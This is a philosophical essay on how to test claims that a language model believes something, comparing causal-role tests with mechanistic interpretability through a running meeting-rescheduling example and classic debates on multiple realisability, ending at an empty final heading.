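# Testing claims about what a language model believes: causal role or mechanism

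## What does it mean to say that a model believes something?

A large language model is a program trained on text to predict how text continues, which most people encounter as a chatbot. Users and researchers describe these models in psychological terms, saying, for example, that a model knows the capital of France or thinks the user is a beginner. A belief attribution is the claim that a system believes a particular proposition. Philosophers disagree about what would make such a claim true of a machine. Researchers can check one in two broad ways. They can test whether something in the model has the causes and effects that a belief should have, or look for the parts of the network that produce the behaviour that suggests the belief.

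Suppose that a user tells a chatbot, "The planning meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday," and then asks for help with the week. It is natural to say that the model now believes that the meeting is on Thursday. If it does, several things ought to follow:

- When the user asks which day the meeting is on, the model answers "Thursday", however the user words the question.
- When the user asks for a schedule, the model puts the meeting on Thursday and treats the old Tuesday slot as free.
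- When the user adds that the slides are due the day before the meeting, the model works out that they are due on Wednesday.
- When a later message moves the meeting to Friday, the answer, the schedule and the deadline all change.

Almost any chatbot will manage the first item. So would a trivial program that prints the last weekday in the message, though it would fail on "moved to Thursday from Tuesday". That program could not produce anything useful about the slides. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make a related point with tracks in the snow. A walker can learn from the tracks which animals have passed, but the snow only carries that information and does not know anything about wildlife. A correct answer from a language model shows that the information is somewhere in the model, but attributing a belief to the model claims more than that.

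Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition (roughly, what a sentence expresses). Wanting, intending and supposing are others. To say that a model believes something, we need to identify both the proposition and the attitude. A list of active concepts doesn't identify the proposition. David Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the attitude. If the user had written "Suppose the meeting moved to Thursday: who couldn't come?", the model would reason about a Thursday meeting in much the same way as if it believed the meeting had moved, but it should still put the meeting on Tuesday in the real schedule. Attitudes can also come in degrees.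 Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and a model that had read two conflicting messages might reasonably have a credence of about one half in Thursday.

### Four accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind, available for reasoning and action. Jerry Fodor, the best-known of them, took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". Others think they are more like maps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that moving one item on a map changes its relations to everything else at once, whereas after a sentence changes, the thinker still has to infer the consequences. If the model stored the week as something like a calendar grid, moving the meeting to Thursday would also remove it from Tuesday. Either way, a representationalist wants evidence of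 a state inside the network that represents the meeting as being on Thursday and that the network uses when it answers and plans.

Functionalists hold that what makes a state a belief is its causal role: what brings it about, what it does to other states, and what behaviour it leads to. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam modelled mental states on the states of an abstract computer, whose program consists of rules of the form "in state S, given input I, go into state S′ and produce output O". A belief that it will rain is then no simple disposition to carry an umbrella. It leads to carrying one only when the machine is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. David Lewis later gave a general recipe, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) sets out: write down everything the theory asserts about mental states, replace each mental term with a variable, and assert that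 there are states related in that way. For the meeting, a very small version would be:

∃x ∃y (reading the announcement tends to cause x, and x together with y tends to cause a Thursday entry in the schedule, and x tends to cause the answer "Thursday")

Here x stands for the belief and y for the goal of giving the user a workable schedule, and no mental words appear. The state that fills the place of x in a given system is the realiser of the belief, and different systems may have different realisers (philosophers call this multiple realisability). A functionalist counts evidence about causes as well as effects. The answer "Thursday" should depend on the announcement, and if the model gave the same answer without having read it, that would count against attributing the belief to it.

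Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of tendencies to act and react as though the proposition were true. Older versions faced the problem that no single behaviour goes with a belief. Someone who believes it will rain but likes getting wet, for example, will leave the umbrella at home. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a more liberal version that includes tendencies to draw inferences and to have conscious experiences, such as surprise. On his view, the underlying architecture doesn't matter as long as it robustly supports the pattern. Since nobody knows how to settle whether a machine has experiences, he defines a substitute, "belief\*", that leaves them out. Roughly, a language model has a belief\* that P if it consistently outputs P when asked, uses P when it is relevant to something else, rarely denies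 P, draws the obvious consequences, and continues to do all this until it is given contrary evidence. This is very close to the list for the meeting. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 had some beliefs\*, such as that Paris is the capital of France, but did not meet the definition on much else. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the element two places to the right of manganese, it answered iron and then, in the same reply, cobalt. Because this is a single question to a model that newer ones have replaced, his definition is more useful than his assessment of the models.

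Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out meanings and beliefs together from what the speaker does. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from physical laws, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. On his view, the system has those beliefs if the third method captures a pattern in its behaviour that the other two miss. The evidence for a belief is therefore that attributing it predicts a wide range of behaviour well. For example, "it believes the meeting is on Thursday and is trying to help" should predict the schedule, the deadline and the reaction to a correction better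 than "it repeats the last weekday" does. Both philosophers accepted that two incompatible interpretations might sometimes do equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right.

The four views overlap more than their names suggest. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and one can treat a dispositionalist as a functionalist who thinks that only a state's effects define it. For language models, the disagreement that matters most in practice is whether a sufficiently good pattern of behaviour is enough for belief, or whether the right sort of state must also produce that behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) divide the question in this way in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treating internal representations and dispositions to act separately. In the 2024 preprint, they concluded that language models have robust internal representations, but left open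 whether they have stable enough dispositions to act. A model could therefore meet many of a representationalist's requirements for belief without meeting a dispositionalist's.

A different worry is that a model's internal states may not be held to a standard of truth, as beliefs are. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is the head chef of a French restaurant. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states held to this standard, because training selects its states for how well they help to predict the next piece of text. A false picture of the world would do that job perfectly well if it made prediction easier. Developers then usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers. Where those ratings reward truthfulness, Hofweber and colleagues think, truth can become part of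 what the states are for, and the states can become beliefs. If this is right, two networks with identical weights and behaviour could differ in whether they believe anything, because their training histories differ, and no experiment on the finished networks would reveal the difference. A functionalist who looks only at present causes and effects would deny that the two networks differ in what they believe.

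### What happens inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. Researchers call each token's running total the residual stream. Chalmers uses ten thousand numbers per token as a round figure for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A network's activations are all the numbers it computes while processing an input.

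Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, an attention head weights the earlier tokens by relevance and copies in a mixture of their information. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give the example of linking "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The rest of the layer processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the network turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

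The weights are the numbers that determine all these computations. Training adjusts them, and in ordinary use they then stay the same across conversations. The activations are new for every input. After the model has written "The meeting is on", the activations at "on" have to make "Thursday" more likely than "Tuesday" as the next word. Only attention heads move information between token positions, so one or more of them must have moved the information about the day from the announcement to "on", possibly through tokens in between.

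Philosophers call a belief dispositional if a person holds it even while asleep, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, and call a judgment occurrent if the person is actively making it. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights encode dispositional attitudes and its activations encode occurrent ones. This works well for Paris but less well for the meeting. Nothing in the weights concerns this particular meeting, and the model has no trace of it in a new conversation without the announcement. Yet while the model is writing a paragraph about the catering, it need not be computing anything about Thursday either. The activations at the announcement's tokens are still there for attention heads to use later, so the belief, if it is one, is a standing one that lasts only as long as the conversation. Researchers have to change the weights to alter what a model has stored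 about Paris, but for the meeting they can change the prompt or the activations it produces.

### Two kinds of test

A causal-role test changes the inputs, the training or an internal state, and checks whether the effects are those the attributed state should have. For the meeting, the simplest version replaces "Thursday" with "Friday" in the announcement and checks whether the answer, the schedule and the deadline for the slides all shift by a day. A tester can also make changes that should not affect the belief, such as translating the announcement into French, and changes that should remove it, such as adding a follow-up message that withdraws the announcement. A more invasive version keeps the text the same and alters the activations to resemble those a Friday announcement would have produced. These are all causal-role tests because the attribution itself supplies the prediction. If the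 answer changes to "Friday" but the slides are still due on Wednesday, then whatever the tester altered played at most part of the belief's role.

Identifying a mechanism means finding which components of the network produce a behaviour and what each contributes. Millière and Buckner take the term from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is an organised system of components whose activities and interactions produce some phenomenon. In a neural network the mechanism is usually a circuit, a subset of the components and connections responsible for the network's behaviour on a task. Finding the circuit in the meeting example would mean learning which attention heads carry "Thursday" to the point where the model answers, how the network ties "Thursday" to the meeting and not to some other appointment in the message, and what keeps the model from answering "Tuesday".

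Tests of causal role and mechanism overlap, because researchers find mechanisms by intervening. To learn whether an attention head matters, they switch it off or replace its output and see whether the answer changes. The same experiment can serve both purposes, depending on what the experimenter concludes from it. The first possible conclusion is that some state has the effects of a belief about the meeting. This can be well supported even when nobody knows which heads are involved. The second is that a particular head moves the name of the day from one place to another. This could be true of a network that does nothing else with the information, and few people would want to say that such a network believes anything.

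### The model, the character and the persona

Suppose that the user adds: "Priya has been on leave and hasn't seen the announcement. When will she turn up?" The right answer is Tuesday. To give it, the model must represent Priya as believing that the meeting is on Tuesday while still representing the meeting itself as being on Thursday. Psychologists test young children with stories of this kind, and Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot in the child's place: someone moves the pills while the robot is out of the room, and it goes to the old drawer. The robot holds that false belief itself, but here the belief is Priya's, and someone who found "the meeting is on Tuesday" in the model's activations could easily mistake it for the model's own. Hofweber and colleagues note that a network might represent the people who produce text simply because that helps it to predict what they will write.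 If so, language models may contain many representations of other people's beliefs.

A model can also express a belief as part of a persona. Suppose the user asks the model to play a forgetful office assistant who never hears about changes. If the user then asks what day the meeting is, the model will answer "Tuesday", in the first person and with apparent conviction. The answer is evidence of what the persona would say, but it may not be evidence of what the model itself believes, just as an actor can voice a character's opinions without sharing them.

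A tester can distinguish these cases by choosing what to change. Telling the model that Priya has now read the announcement should change its answer about Priya but not its answer about the schedule. Telling it to drop the role should bring back "Thursday" without any new information about the meeting. Correcting the announcement should change its answer about the schedule, but not the answer it gives as a persona who never hears of changes. The method is limited because developers also train a chatbot's ordinary helpful manner into it, and it is unclear whether there is a speaker behind that manner whose beliefs could differ from what the assistant says. This hardly matters for the meeting, since the assistant's answers and the model's planning would normally agree, but it matters a great deal when testing whether a model is lying.

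### Chalmers's programme

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the project of explaining AI systems in terms of their propositional attitudes. The project descends from a philosophical exercise of the 1970s, in which Lewis imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl and have to work out from them what he believes, desires and means. Davidson had set the same problem with only Karl's behaviour as evidence. For a neural network, we start from computational facts about its weights, activations, inputs and outputs, along with relevant facts about its environment. Nobody has ever had all the physical facts about a person, but researchers with access to a language model's weights can record every activation.

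Chalmers sets the field the goal of "thought logging", a system that would list a model's attitudes as they change over time. His sample log, from chess, has entries for a goal (to win), a judgment with a credence of 0.8 (that a certain queen move will win) and the action that follows. In the meeting example, a log might show a judgment that the meeting is on Thursday, a goal of producing a schedule without clashes, and later a judgment that the slides are due on Wednesday. An ideal log would also record which attitudes were reasons for others and which internal mechanisms were responsible for each. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q. A real log would have to include only active or important attitudes.

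Existing methods fall well short of this, as Chalmers says. A probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off the activations, usually handles one proposition that the researcher has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, can find things the researcher didn't choose, but these are mostly concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than whole propositions. Some models write out their reasoning in sentences, but these are often inaccurate about what led to the answer. Of the work Chalmers describes, a 2024 study by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt comes closest to the meeting example. They combined probes for names and for countries with a third that detects which name goes with which country, which let them read off propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. The same approach might in principle recover which meeting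 goes with which day.

Any such log needs a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers draws two principles from the many philosophical theories. The information principle ties a state's content to the causes it correlates with, so a state represents the meeting's day if it varies with the day in the announcement. The use principle ties content to the state's effects, so a state represents the meeting's day if it drives answers and plans that suit that day. Researchers usually check the first with a probe and the second by intervening on the state. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough by itself. The information principle works well for perception but badly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle tends to leave several interpretations open. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025)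 requires accuracy, coherence and uniformity as well as use.

A belief, unlike a state that merely passes a signal along, can be wrong. Millière and Buckner accept that the standard of correctness must come from a theory of what the state is for, perhaps one based on training history. Given such a standard, they describe a way to look for mistakes. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and shifting them towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The same test could be run on a model that has read the announcement and nevertheless writes "Tuesday". Its state for the meeting's day may be wrong, or the state may be right and the error may arise between that state and the answer. In the second case, it would be a mistake to say that the model believes the meeting is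 on Tuesday.

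## If a belief can be realised in many ways, does the mechanism matter?

Suppose two language models both handle the announcement about the meeting perfectly, but quite different attention heads carry "Thursday" to the answer in each. Few people would conclude that only one of the models can believe that the meeting is on Thursday. This reaction reflects multiple realisability, the thesis that one kind of mental state can have different realisers in different systems, or in one system at different times. Most analytic philosophers accept it. The thesis does not imply that psychologists can study the mind without studying the brain, although many philosophers have thought it does, or that a language model's circuits are irrelevant to what it believes. There are other arguments for these claims.

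### The argument in steps

Hilary Putnam made the thesis influential in *Psychological Predicates* (1967). His target was the identity theory, according to which each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. The stock example identifies pain with the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. Putnam objected that mammals, reptiles and molluscs have very different nervous systems, and that an octopus can presumably be in pain whatever its nerves are like. Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), extended the reasoning from the mind to every science above the level of physics. Together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

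1. If a kind of mental state is identical with a kind of physical state, then everything in the mental state is also in that physical state.
2. Creatures or machines with very different physical make-ups can be in the same kind of mental state.
3. No one kind of physical state is common to all of them and a plausible candidate for being that mental state.
4. So the mental kind is not identical with any physical kind.
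5. Reducing psychology to physics would require laws that pair each psychological kind with a physical kind.
6. Given premise 3, the only thing to pair a psychological kind with is a list of alternatives, such as "this state in mammals, or that one in octopuses, or some other one in silicon".
7. Such a list is not a physical kind, because its members have nothing physically important in common, and so it cannot appear in a law of physics.
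8. So psychology does not reduce to physics.

Fodor's example was monetary exchange. People have paid each other with banknotes, strings of shells and signed cheques, and a generalisation about monetary exchange covers all of these. A physical description of the same transactions would be a very long list of unrelated items.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which scientists who study animal minds seem to take for granted. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) describes researchers looking for cognition in bees, cuttlefish, plants and slime moulds, and reads this practice as an endorsement of the thesis that cognition can emerge from many structurally distinct systems, "if they are arranged appropriately". Given that condition, someone can accept that many materials and designs will do while insisting that the arrangement has to be of the right sort.

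For a language model, we also need to say what counts as a different realiser. The same weights can run on two makes of chip, and nobody thinks that changing the chip changes what the model believes. Researchers who trace circuits describe attention heads and the information that moves between them, and many kinds of hardware could satisfy that description. The argument therefore makes circuits irrelevant only with a stronger version of premise 2, on which different circuits can realise the same belief. Putnam came to accept something like this stronger premise. In 1988 he turned the argument against functionalism, on the grounds that different programs, as well as different materials, could probably realise a single mental state. We need experiments to find out whether trained networks in fact arrive at different circuits for the same behaviour.

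### From "no particular circuit" to "no circuit matters"

Suppose that the stronger premise is true. The argument still stops at step 8, and the claim about language models needs one more:

9. So the components that a given system uses are irrelevant to whether it has a given belief.

Let B(s) mean that system s believes that the meeting is on Thursday, and let R(c, s) mean that a state of type c realises that belief in s. Two claims are then easy to confuse:

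(a) ∃c ∀s (B(s) → R(c, s))

(b) ∀s (B(s) → ∃c R(c, s))

According to (a), one type of state realises the belief in every system that has it. Anyone who accepts multiple realisability rejects this. According to (b), every system that has the belief has some state that realises it, but the type of state may differ between systems. Multiple realisability gives no reason to reject (b), and functionalists are committed to it, because they hold that having the belief consists in having a state that plays the role.

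This difference corresponds to the one Block and Fodor drew between types and tokens in *What Psychological States Are Not* (1972). (The word "banana" contains three types of letter but six tokens.) They noted that a token of one type may be identical with a token of another even though the types are distinct. So this model's belief about the meeting might just be a certain pattern in its activations, even though belief in general is not any particular pattern. If researchers find a circuit for the belief in another model but not in this one, they have learned almost nothing about whether this model has the belief. If they could show that nothing in this model plays the belief's role, a functionalist would have to stop attributing the belief to it.

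Step 9 also confuses what a belief is with how we find out about it. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, distinguish two senses in which psychology might be autonomous. Ontological autonomy means that mental kinds are not identical with kinds of brain state. Methodological autonomy means that one can and must study the mind independently of whatever implements it. They accept that multiple realisability supports ontological autonomy, given some plausible assumptions, but deny that it supports methodological autonomy.

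In their chess example, people can play with wooden pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a screen, so being a pawn can't consist in having a particular size or shape. The physical details of the pieces don't matter to someone who already knows the rules, but they can help an observer who has to work out the rules by watching games. If all the pieces in the front row are the same size and shape, that is a good clue that they move in the same way. With coconuts there might be no such clue, but it is still a good one where it exists. Nobody has a complete rulebook for belief, let alone for the beliefs of a language model, so researchers are in the observer's position.

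*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) makes a similar case in reply to critics of using language models in linguistics. One critic, Resnik, had warned that dolphins and sharks catch prey by quite different means, dolphins by echolocation and sharks by sensing electric fields. Futrell and Mahowald answer that if dolphins were scientists and could study sharks with easily probed brains, they would learn a great deal about what catching prey requires, partly because the sharks' mechanism differs from their own.

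### Are there really many realisers?

Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), accepted that mental states have varied realisers but argued that this is a problem for psychology. He compared pain with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If all the samples we have tested are jadeite, we have no reason to expect the results to hold for nephrite, so "jade" is a poor term for a scientific law. The realisers of pain are supposed to differ even more than the two minerals do. Kim thought that if a list of unrelated physical states is not a kind (premise 7), the mental property that matches the list is not a scientific kind either. That leaves human pain, octopus pain and so on, each with its own reduction. Physics has precedents for this, since temperature is one property of molecules in a gas and a somewhat different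 one in a solid.

Fodor replied in 1997 that pain is not like jade, because some generalisations about pain seem to hold across its realisers, and we should believe in them if we find them. The dispute therefore depends partly on evidence. For language models, the evidence would be whether a generalisation such as "a system that believes p, and that p implies q, tends to act as though q" holds in the same way for models that work differently. If it doesn't, circuits would matter more to belief attributions on Kim's position, because any question about what belief is would be a question about what it is in a particular model.

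William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, in *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), questioned whether there is as much multiple realisation as philosophers suppose. Philosophers tend to describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. A coarse description lets us say that a person and an octopus are both hungry, whereas a fine enough description would distinguish the brain states of any two people. Describing mental states and brain states at the same level of detail would remove much of the apparent mismatch. Neuroscientists identify brain areas by function as well as chemistry, and they compare areas across species. Bechtel and Mundale also argued from scientific practice that if mental states had many realisers, neuroscience would be irrelevant to psychology. Since it is plainly relevant, they concluded that mental states do not have many realisers.

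McGrath and Russin reject the first premise of that argument for the same reason they give against Fodor, which is that states with many realisers can still be worth studying through one of them. They also think artificial networks make the point about grain harder to defend. We could say that a person and a neural network share a "brain state" only if we defined brain states entirely by function and ignored anatomy. A prefrontal cortex would then be anything that performs a certain function, whether in neurons or silicon, which is how Putnam and Fodor already thought of mental states.

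Lawrence Shapiro's *Multiple Realizations* (2000) poses a dilemma. Either two realisers do not differ in ways that matter, and there is only one realisation, or they do, and no interesting laws cover both. Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, illustrate the first case. Both materials are rigid enough, and nothing else about them affects how the corkscrew works, so it is odd to say that they are two ways of realising a corkscrew. A screw-and-lever corkscrew and one that works in an entirely different way illustrate the second. They are different realisers, but they have very little in common beyond removing corks, which is already part of what "corkscrew" means.

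If a head in each of two models copies the name of the day from the announcement to the answer, the difference between the heads might be like the difference between a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one. Models that go through different steps would be a better candidate for multiple realisation. The other half of the dilemma is less convincing for belief than for corkscrews. A corkscrew has one job, whereas a belief about the meeting combines with other beliefs and with goals, supports inferences and responds to corrections. Two systems could differ in how they do all this and still have a lot in common that is worth knowing.

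### What neural networks add

For most of this debate, the artificial minds under discussion were imaginary. McGrath and Russin call deep neural networks the most plausible man-made realisations of sophisticated mental capacities so far, although they say that proving this for a particular network and capacity would take further technical and philosophical work. It is also unclear how much these networks differ from brains. McGrath and Russin cite studies in which network activations predict human neural responses in several domains. The more closely a network matches the brain, the less useful it is as an example of a different realiser.

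McGrath and Russin are mainly concerned with an older argument against taking neural networks seriously. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are at best "mere implementations" of a system that manipulates symbols by rules, so psychologists who care about the symbols and rules can ignore them. McGrath and Russin think this argument relies on two senses of "implementation". In the strict sense, the specification is complete beforehand, as in chess, so there is nothing to learn from the thing that implements it. In the looser sense that cognitive scientists normally use, the specification is only partial. For example, a network might implement sentence structure while showing that this structure is not quite what linguists had thought.

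Belief is a clear case of partial specification. The four accounts leave open, for example, whether a belief is more like a sentence or a map. If researchers found that a model stores the week as something like a calendar grid, they would know what further behaviour to expect, such as the model getting double bookings right without being asked about them. The finding about the realiser would then improve the description of the role. McGrath and Russin also speculate that theories built without any attention to implementation may be bound to fail, because minds are too complex for anyone to guess the right theory that way.

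### Block's lookup table

All this shows only that mechanisms can be useful evidence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block uses a thought experiment to defend the stronger claim that a system's inner workings partly determine whether it has a mind. On this view, two systems could behave identically even though only one of them has a mind.

Block starts from the best behaviourist definition he can construct: to be intelligent is to have the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then imagines programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's contributions are all sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations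 that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user then types C, the machine does the same with conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence. The machine meets the definition, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because somebody else thought of every clever remark it makes.

Nobody could build it, because even if the user typed only a hundred words from a vocabulary of a thousand, there would be 1,000^100, or 10^300, possible inputs, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Block's argument only requires that it be possible in principle, because a definition has to cover possible cases as well as actual ones.

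Block denies that this reasoning would rule out intelligence in every machine simply because people design them all. He says a machine that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, just as we do even though we owe ours partly to our parents. He compares the lookup table instead to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He also answers the complaint that the machine could not discuss this morning's news by pointing out that an intelligent castaway could not do so either.

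Some philosophers would still judge by behaviour alone. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system needs only an input-output architecture comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. Anyone who holds that inputs and outputs settle whether a system thinks must accept that the table thinks or find a fault in its outputs.

Block's argument rules out intelligence only in systems that produce their behaviour by looking up responses in a table. He agrees that Martians whose minds worked on quite different principles from ours could be intelligent, and that denying this would be chauvinism. He does not know what the table lacks, beyond some "richness" of processing that might involve general principles of learning and problem solving. So his view is compatible with multiple realisability, but an experimenter can't use it to decide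 which circuit to look for.

A language model cannot be a table of this kind, since it has far too few weights to store 10^300 replies. But it could be rather like one for a particular question. If the same question and answer appeared thousands of times in training, the model may reproduce the answer without using the information for anything else. The limit on storage does not rule this out, so the tester has to test whether the model can use the information in combinations that did not appear in training.

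### One cause behind many judgements

Gareth Evans's *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981) gives a more definite idea of what a lookup table lacks. Evans asks what it could mean to say that ordinary speakers know the rules of their language when they can't state them. His example is a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One theory of what a speaker knows has a hundred rules, each giving the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty-one rules, one for each name, one for each predicate, and one for putting them together. Both theories assign the same meanings to the sentences, so a test of whether the speaker understands all hundred cannot distinguish them.

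Evans argued that they nevertheless differ as claims about causes. If the speaker knows the twenty-one rules, a single state helps to explain her understanding of all ten sentences that contain a given name. An injury that destroyed this state would stop her understanding all ten. She could also have learned the name from a few of the sentences and then understood the others immediately. If she knows the hundred rules, she could stop understanding any one sentence and still understand the rest. In the 1980s, Martin Davies developed this into a general requirement that where a theory derives several conclusions from one rule, the speaker's corresponding judgements should have a common causal factor.

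The same requirement makes sense for the meeting. If the model believes that the meeting is on Thursday, there should be something that helps to explain the answer "Thursday", the entry in the schedule and the Wednesday deadline for the slides, so that changing it changes all of them. Block's table fails this requirement because no state in the machine is about the day of the meeting in particular. The machine's place in its list depends on everything typed so far, and moving it to the matching place in a conversation about Friday would change all its later replies. But its place after "the meeting is on Thursday" and a remark about catering has nothing in common with its place after the same announcement and a remark about parking, except that a programmer had the same fact in mind when writing both.

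Evans thought that belief requires more than a common cause. A rat may have a single state that makes it avoid a certain food. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can avoid it too, but can also warn a friend or give it to an enemy, depending on what she wants. A belief must therefore be a common cause that is available for many different purposes. Both conditions concern the pattern of causes and effects. They require one state where the table has many, but they do not specify which components make up that state.

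### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon thought that neural networks might fail to meet even a requirement of this sort. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), they argue that people ordinarily treat beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that each can be gained or lost, and can affect behaviour, separately from the others. Suppose a woman wants to send some emails, which she can do from her office, and also wants to see her assistant, who is there. On the everyday view, it makes sense to say that she went to the office because of the emails and that her other reason for going played no part.

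They then trained a small network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge sixteen simple propositions about animals, some true, such as that dogs have fur, and some false. It learned all sixteen and also correctly judged some propositions it had not been trained on. They trained a second network on the same sixteen and a seventeenth, that fish have eggs, so it had, so to speak, one more belief than the first. When they compared the weights of the two networks, they could not find a part of the second that stored the extra proposition. The differences were spread throughout, and every weight was involved in every judgement. They also argued that all the networks that could store "dogs have fur" would have nothing in common that could be described in terms of units and weights. They concluded that if human memory works like this, there are no such things as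 beliefs.

Dennett replied that everyday psychology makes no claim about discrete inner states, so the network does not threaten it. Andy Clark and Paul Smolensky argued that the weights were the wrong place to look, or at least the wrong level of description. Networks with very different weights can group their inputs in similar ways, and we can see this similarity only by analysing how the hidden units respond or the geometry of the weights as a whole. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied in 1994 that items of information stored in overlapping form can each have their own causal role, because whether an item has one depends on what would happen under different changes to the network, not on whether the items are stored in separate places.

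Ramsey, Stich and Garon anticipated the suggestion that beliefs are patterns of activation. They replied that activations come and go, whereas people keep their beliefs while thinking about something else. This objection has force for what a language model learned in training, but less for what it believes about the meeting, since the activations at the announcement's tokens last as long as the conversation does. The 1990 network had no such states, which outlast a passing thought without being spread through the weights. Comparing two tiny networks can't answer the empirical questions of whether these states are discrete enough and whether one can change a single fact stored in the weights without changing the rest.

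In their replies, Clark, Smolensky, and Forster and Saidel, like Evans, look for a belief's discreteness in its causes and effects, or in a higher-level description that captures them. Failure to find a separate set of weights for each proposition would count against beliefs only if discreteness required each belief to have a separate location.

### Cappelen and Dever's case against looking inside

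Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, take the opposite side from Block. Their thesis, as quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), is that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". They begin with everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They then use the connections between mental states to infer others, since a system that answers questions presumably has beliefs about the answers and some aim in giving them. They say that they are not functionalists and that their argument does not assume functionalism.

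As part of their case, Cappelen and Dever attack what they call the "just an X" fallacy. Sceptics often describe how language models work, for instance that they predict the next word, and conclude that the models are just autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, and a van Gogh is pigment in oil, but it would be silly to conclude that either is worthless. A sceptic can add the premise that word prediction fully explains what the models do. But if "what the models do" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that they understand, and if it excludes this, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

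This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a description of a mechanism that there is no belief, but it doesn't show that mechanisms are irrelevant. A banknote made of cotton can be worth a hundred dollars, but not if someone printed it at home. Evidence about mechanisms can also support Cappelen and Dever's side of this dispute. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the training objective reveals little about how models meet it, and that the sophisticated mechanisms researchers have found inside models make it increasingly hard to say that they lack understanding.

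Cappelen and Dever also criticise mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report the criticism as the claim that the field's results are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states. Cappelen and Dever imagine that the brain contains a "Chomsky module", which constrains what the brain does but is not directly involved in its neural circuitry. Someone who recorded only which neurons fire would never discover the module, but any explanation of how the brain works would have to include it.

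If there were such a module, circuit-tracing could miss something important. But the module is itself part of the brain's inner organisation, so the example points to a possible limit of one method of studying that organisation. It gives little reason to think the organisation doesn't matter. Evidence can also be useful without being necessary or sufficient. A detective would still use a fingerprint found at the scene of a burglary, even though burglars can wear gloves and innocent visitors leave prints.

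Friedman and Duede have a more practical reason to think that examining a model's internals is not sufficient. A person can accept something without believing it, as a defence lawyer might accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial. Her acceptance resembles a belief in many ways, since it guides what she says and does in court and has to be consistent with other things she accepts there. But belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, whereas acceptance changes with what is at stake. A probe that detects a state in one type of context could be detecting either. To tell them apart, one has to vary the context and observe what the system does.

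Friedman and Duede add an example from biology in which researchers needed to know about behaviour before they could find a mechanism. Weakly electric fish sense distortions in an electric field. By watching them hunt, scientists worked out that signals across a wide field are mainly attempts at communication, while narrow ones come from prey. They discovered how the fish filter the two only when they applied narrow signals in the laboratory. Friedman and Duede say that, unlike Cappelen and Dever, they do not dismiss work on mechanisms, but they want the study of behaviour in varied settings to come first and guide that work.

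### Real patterns

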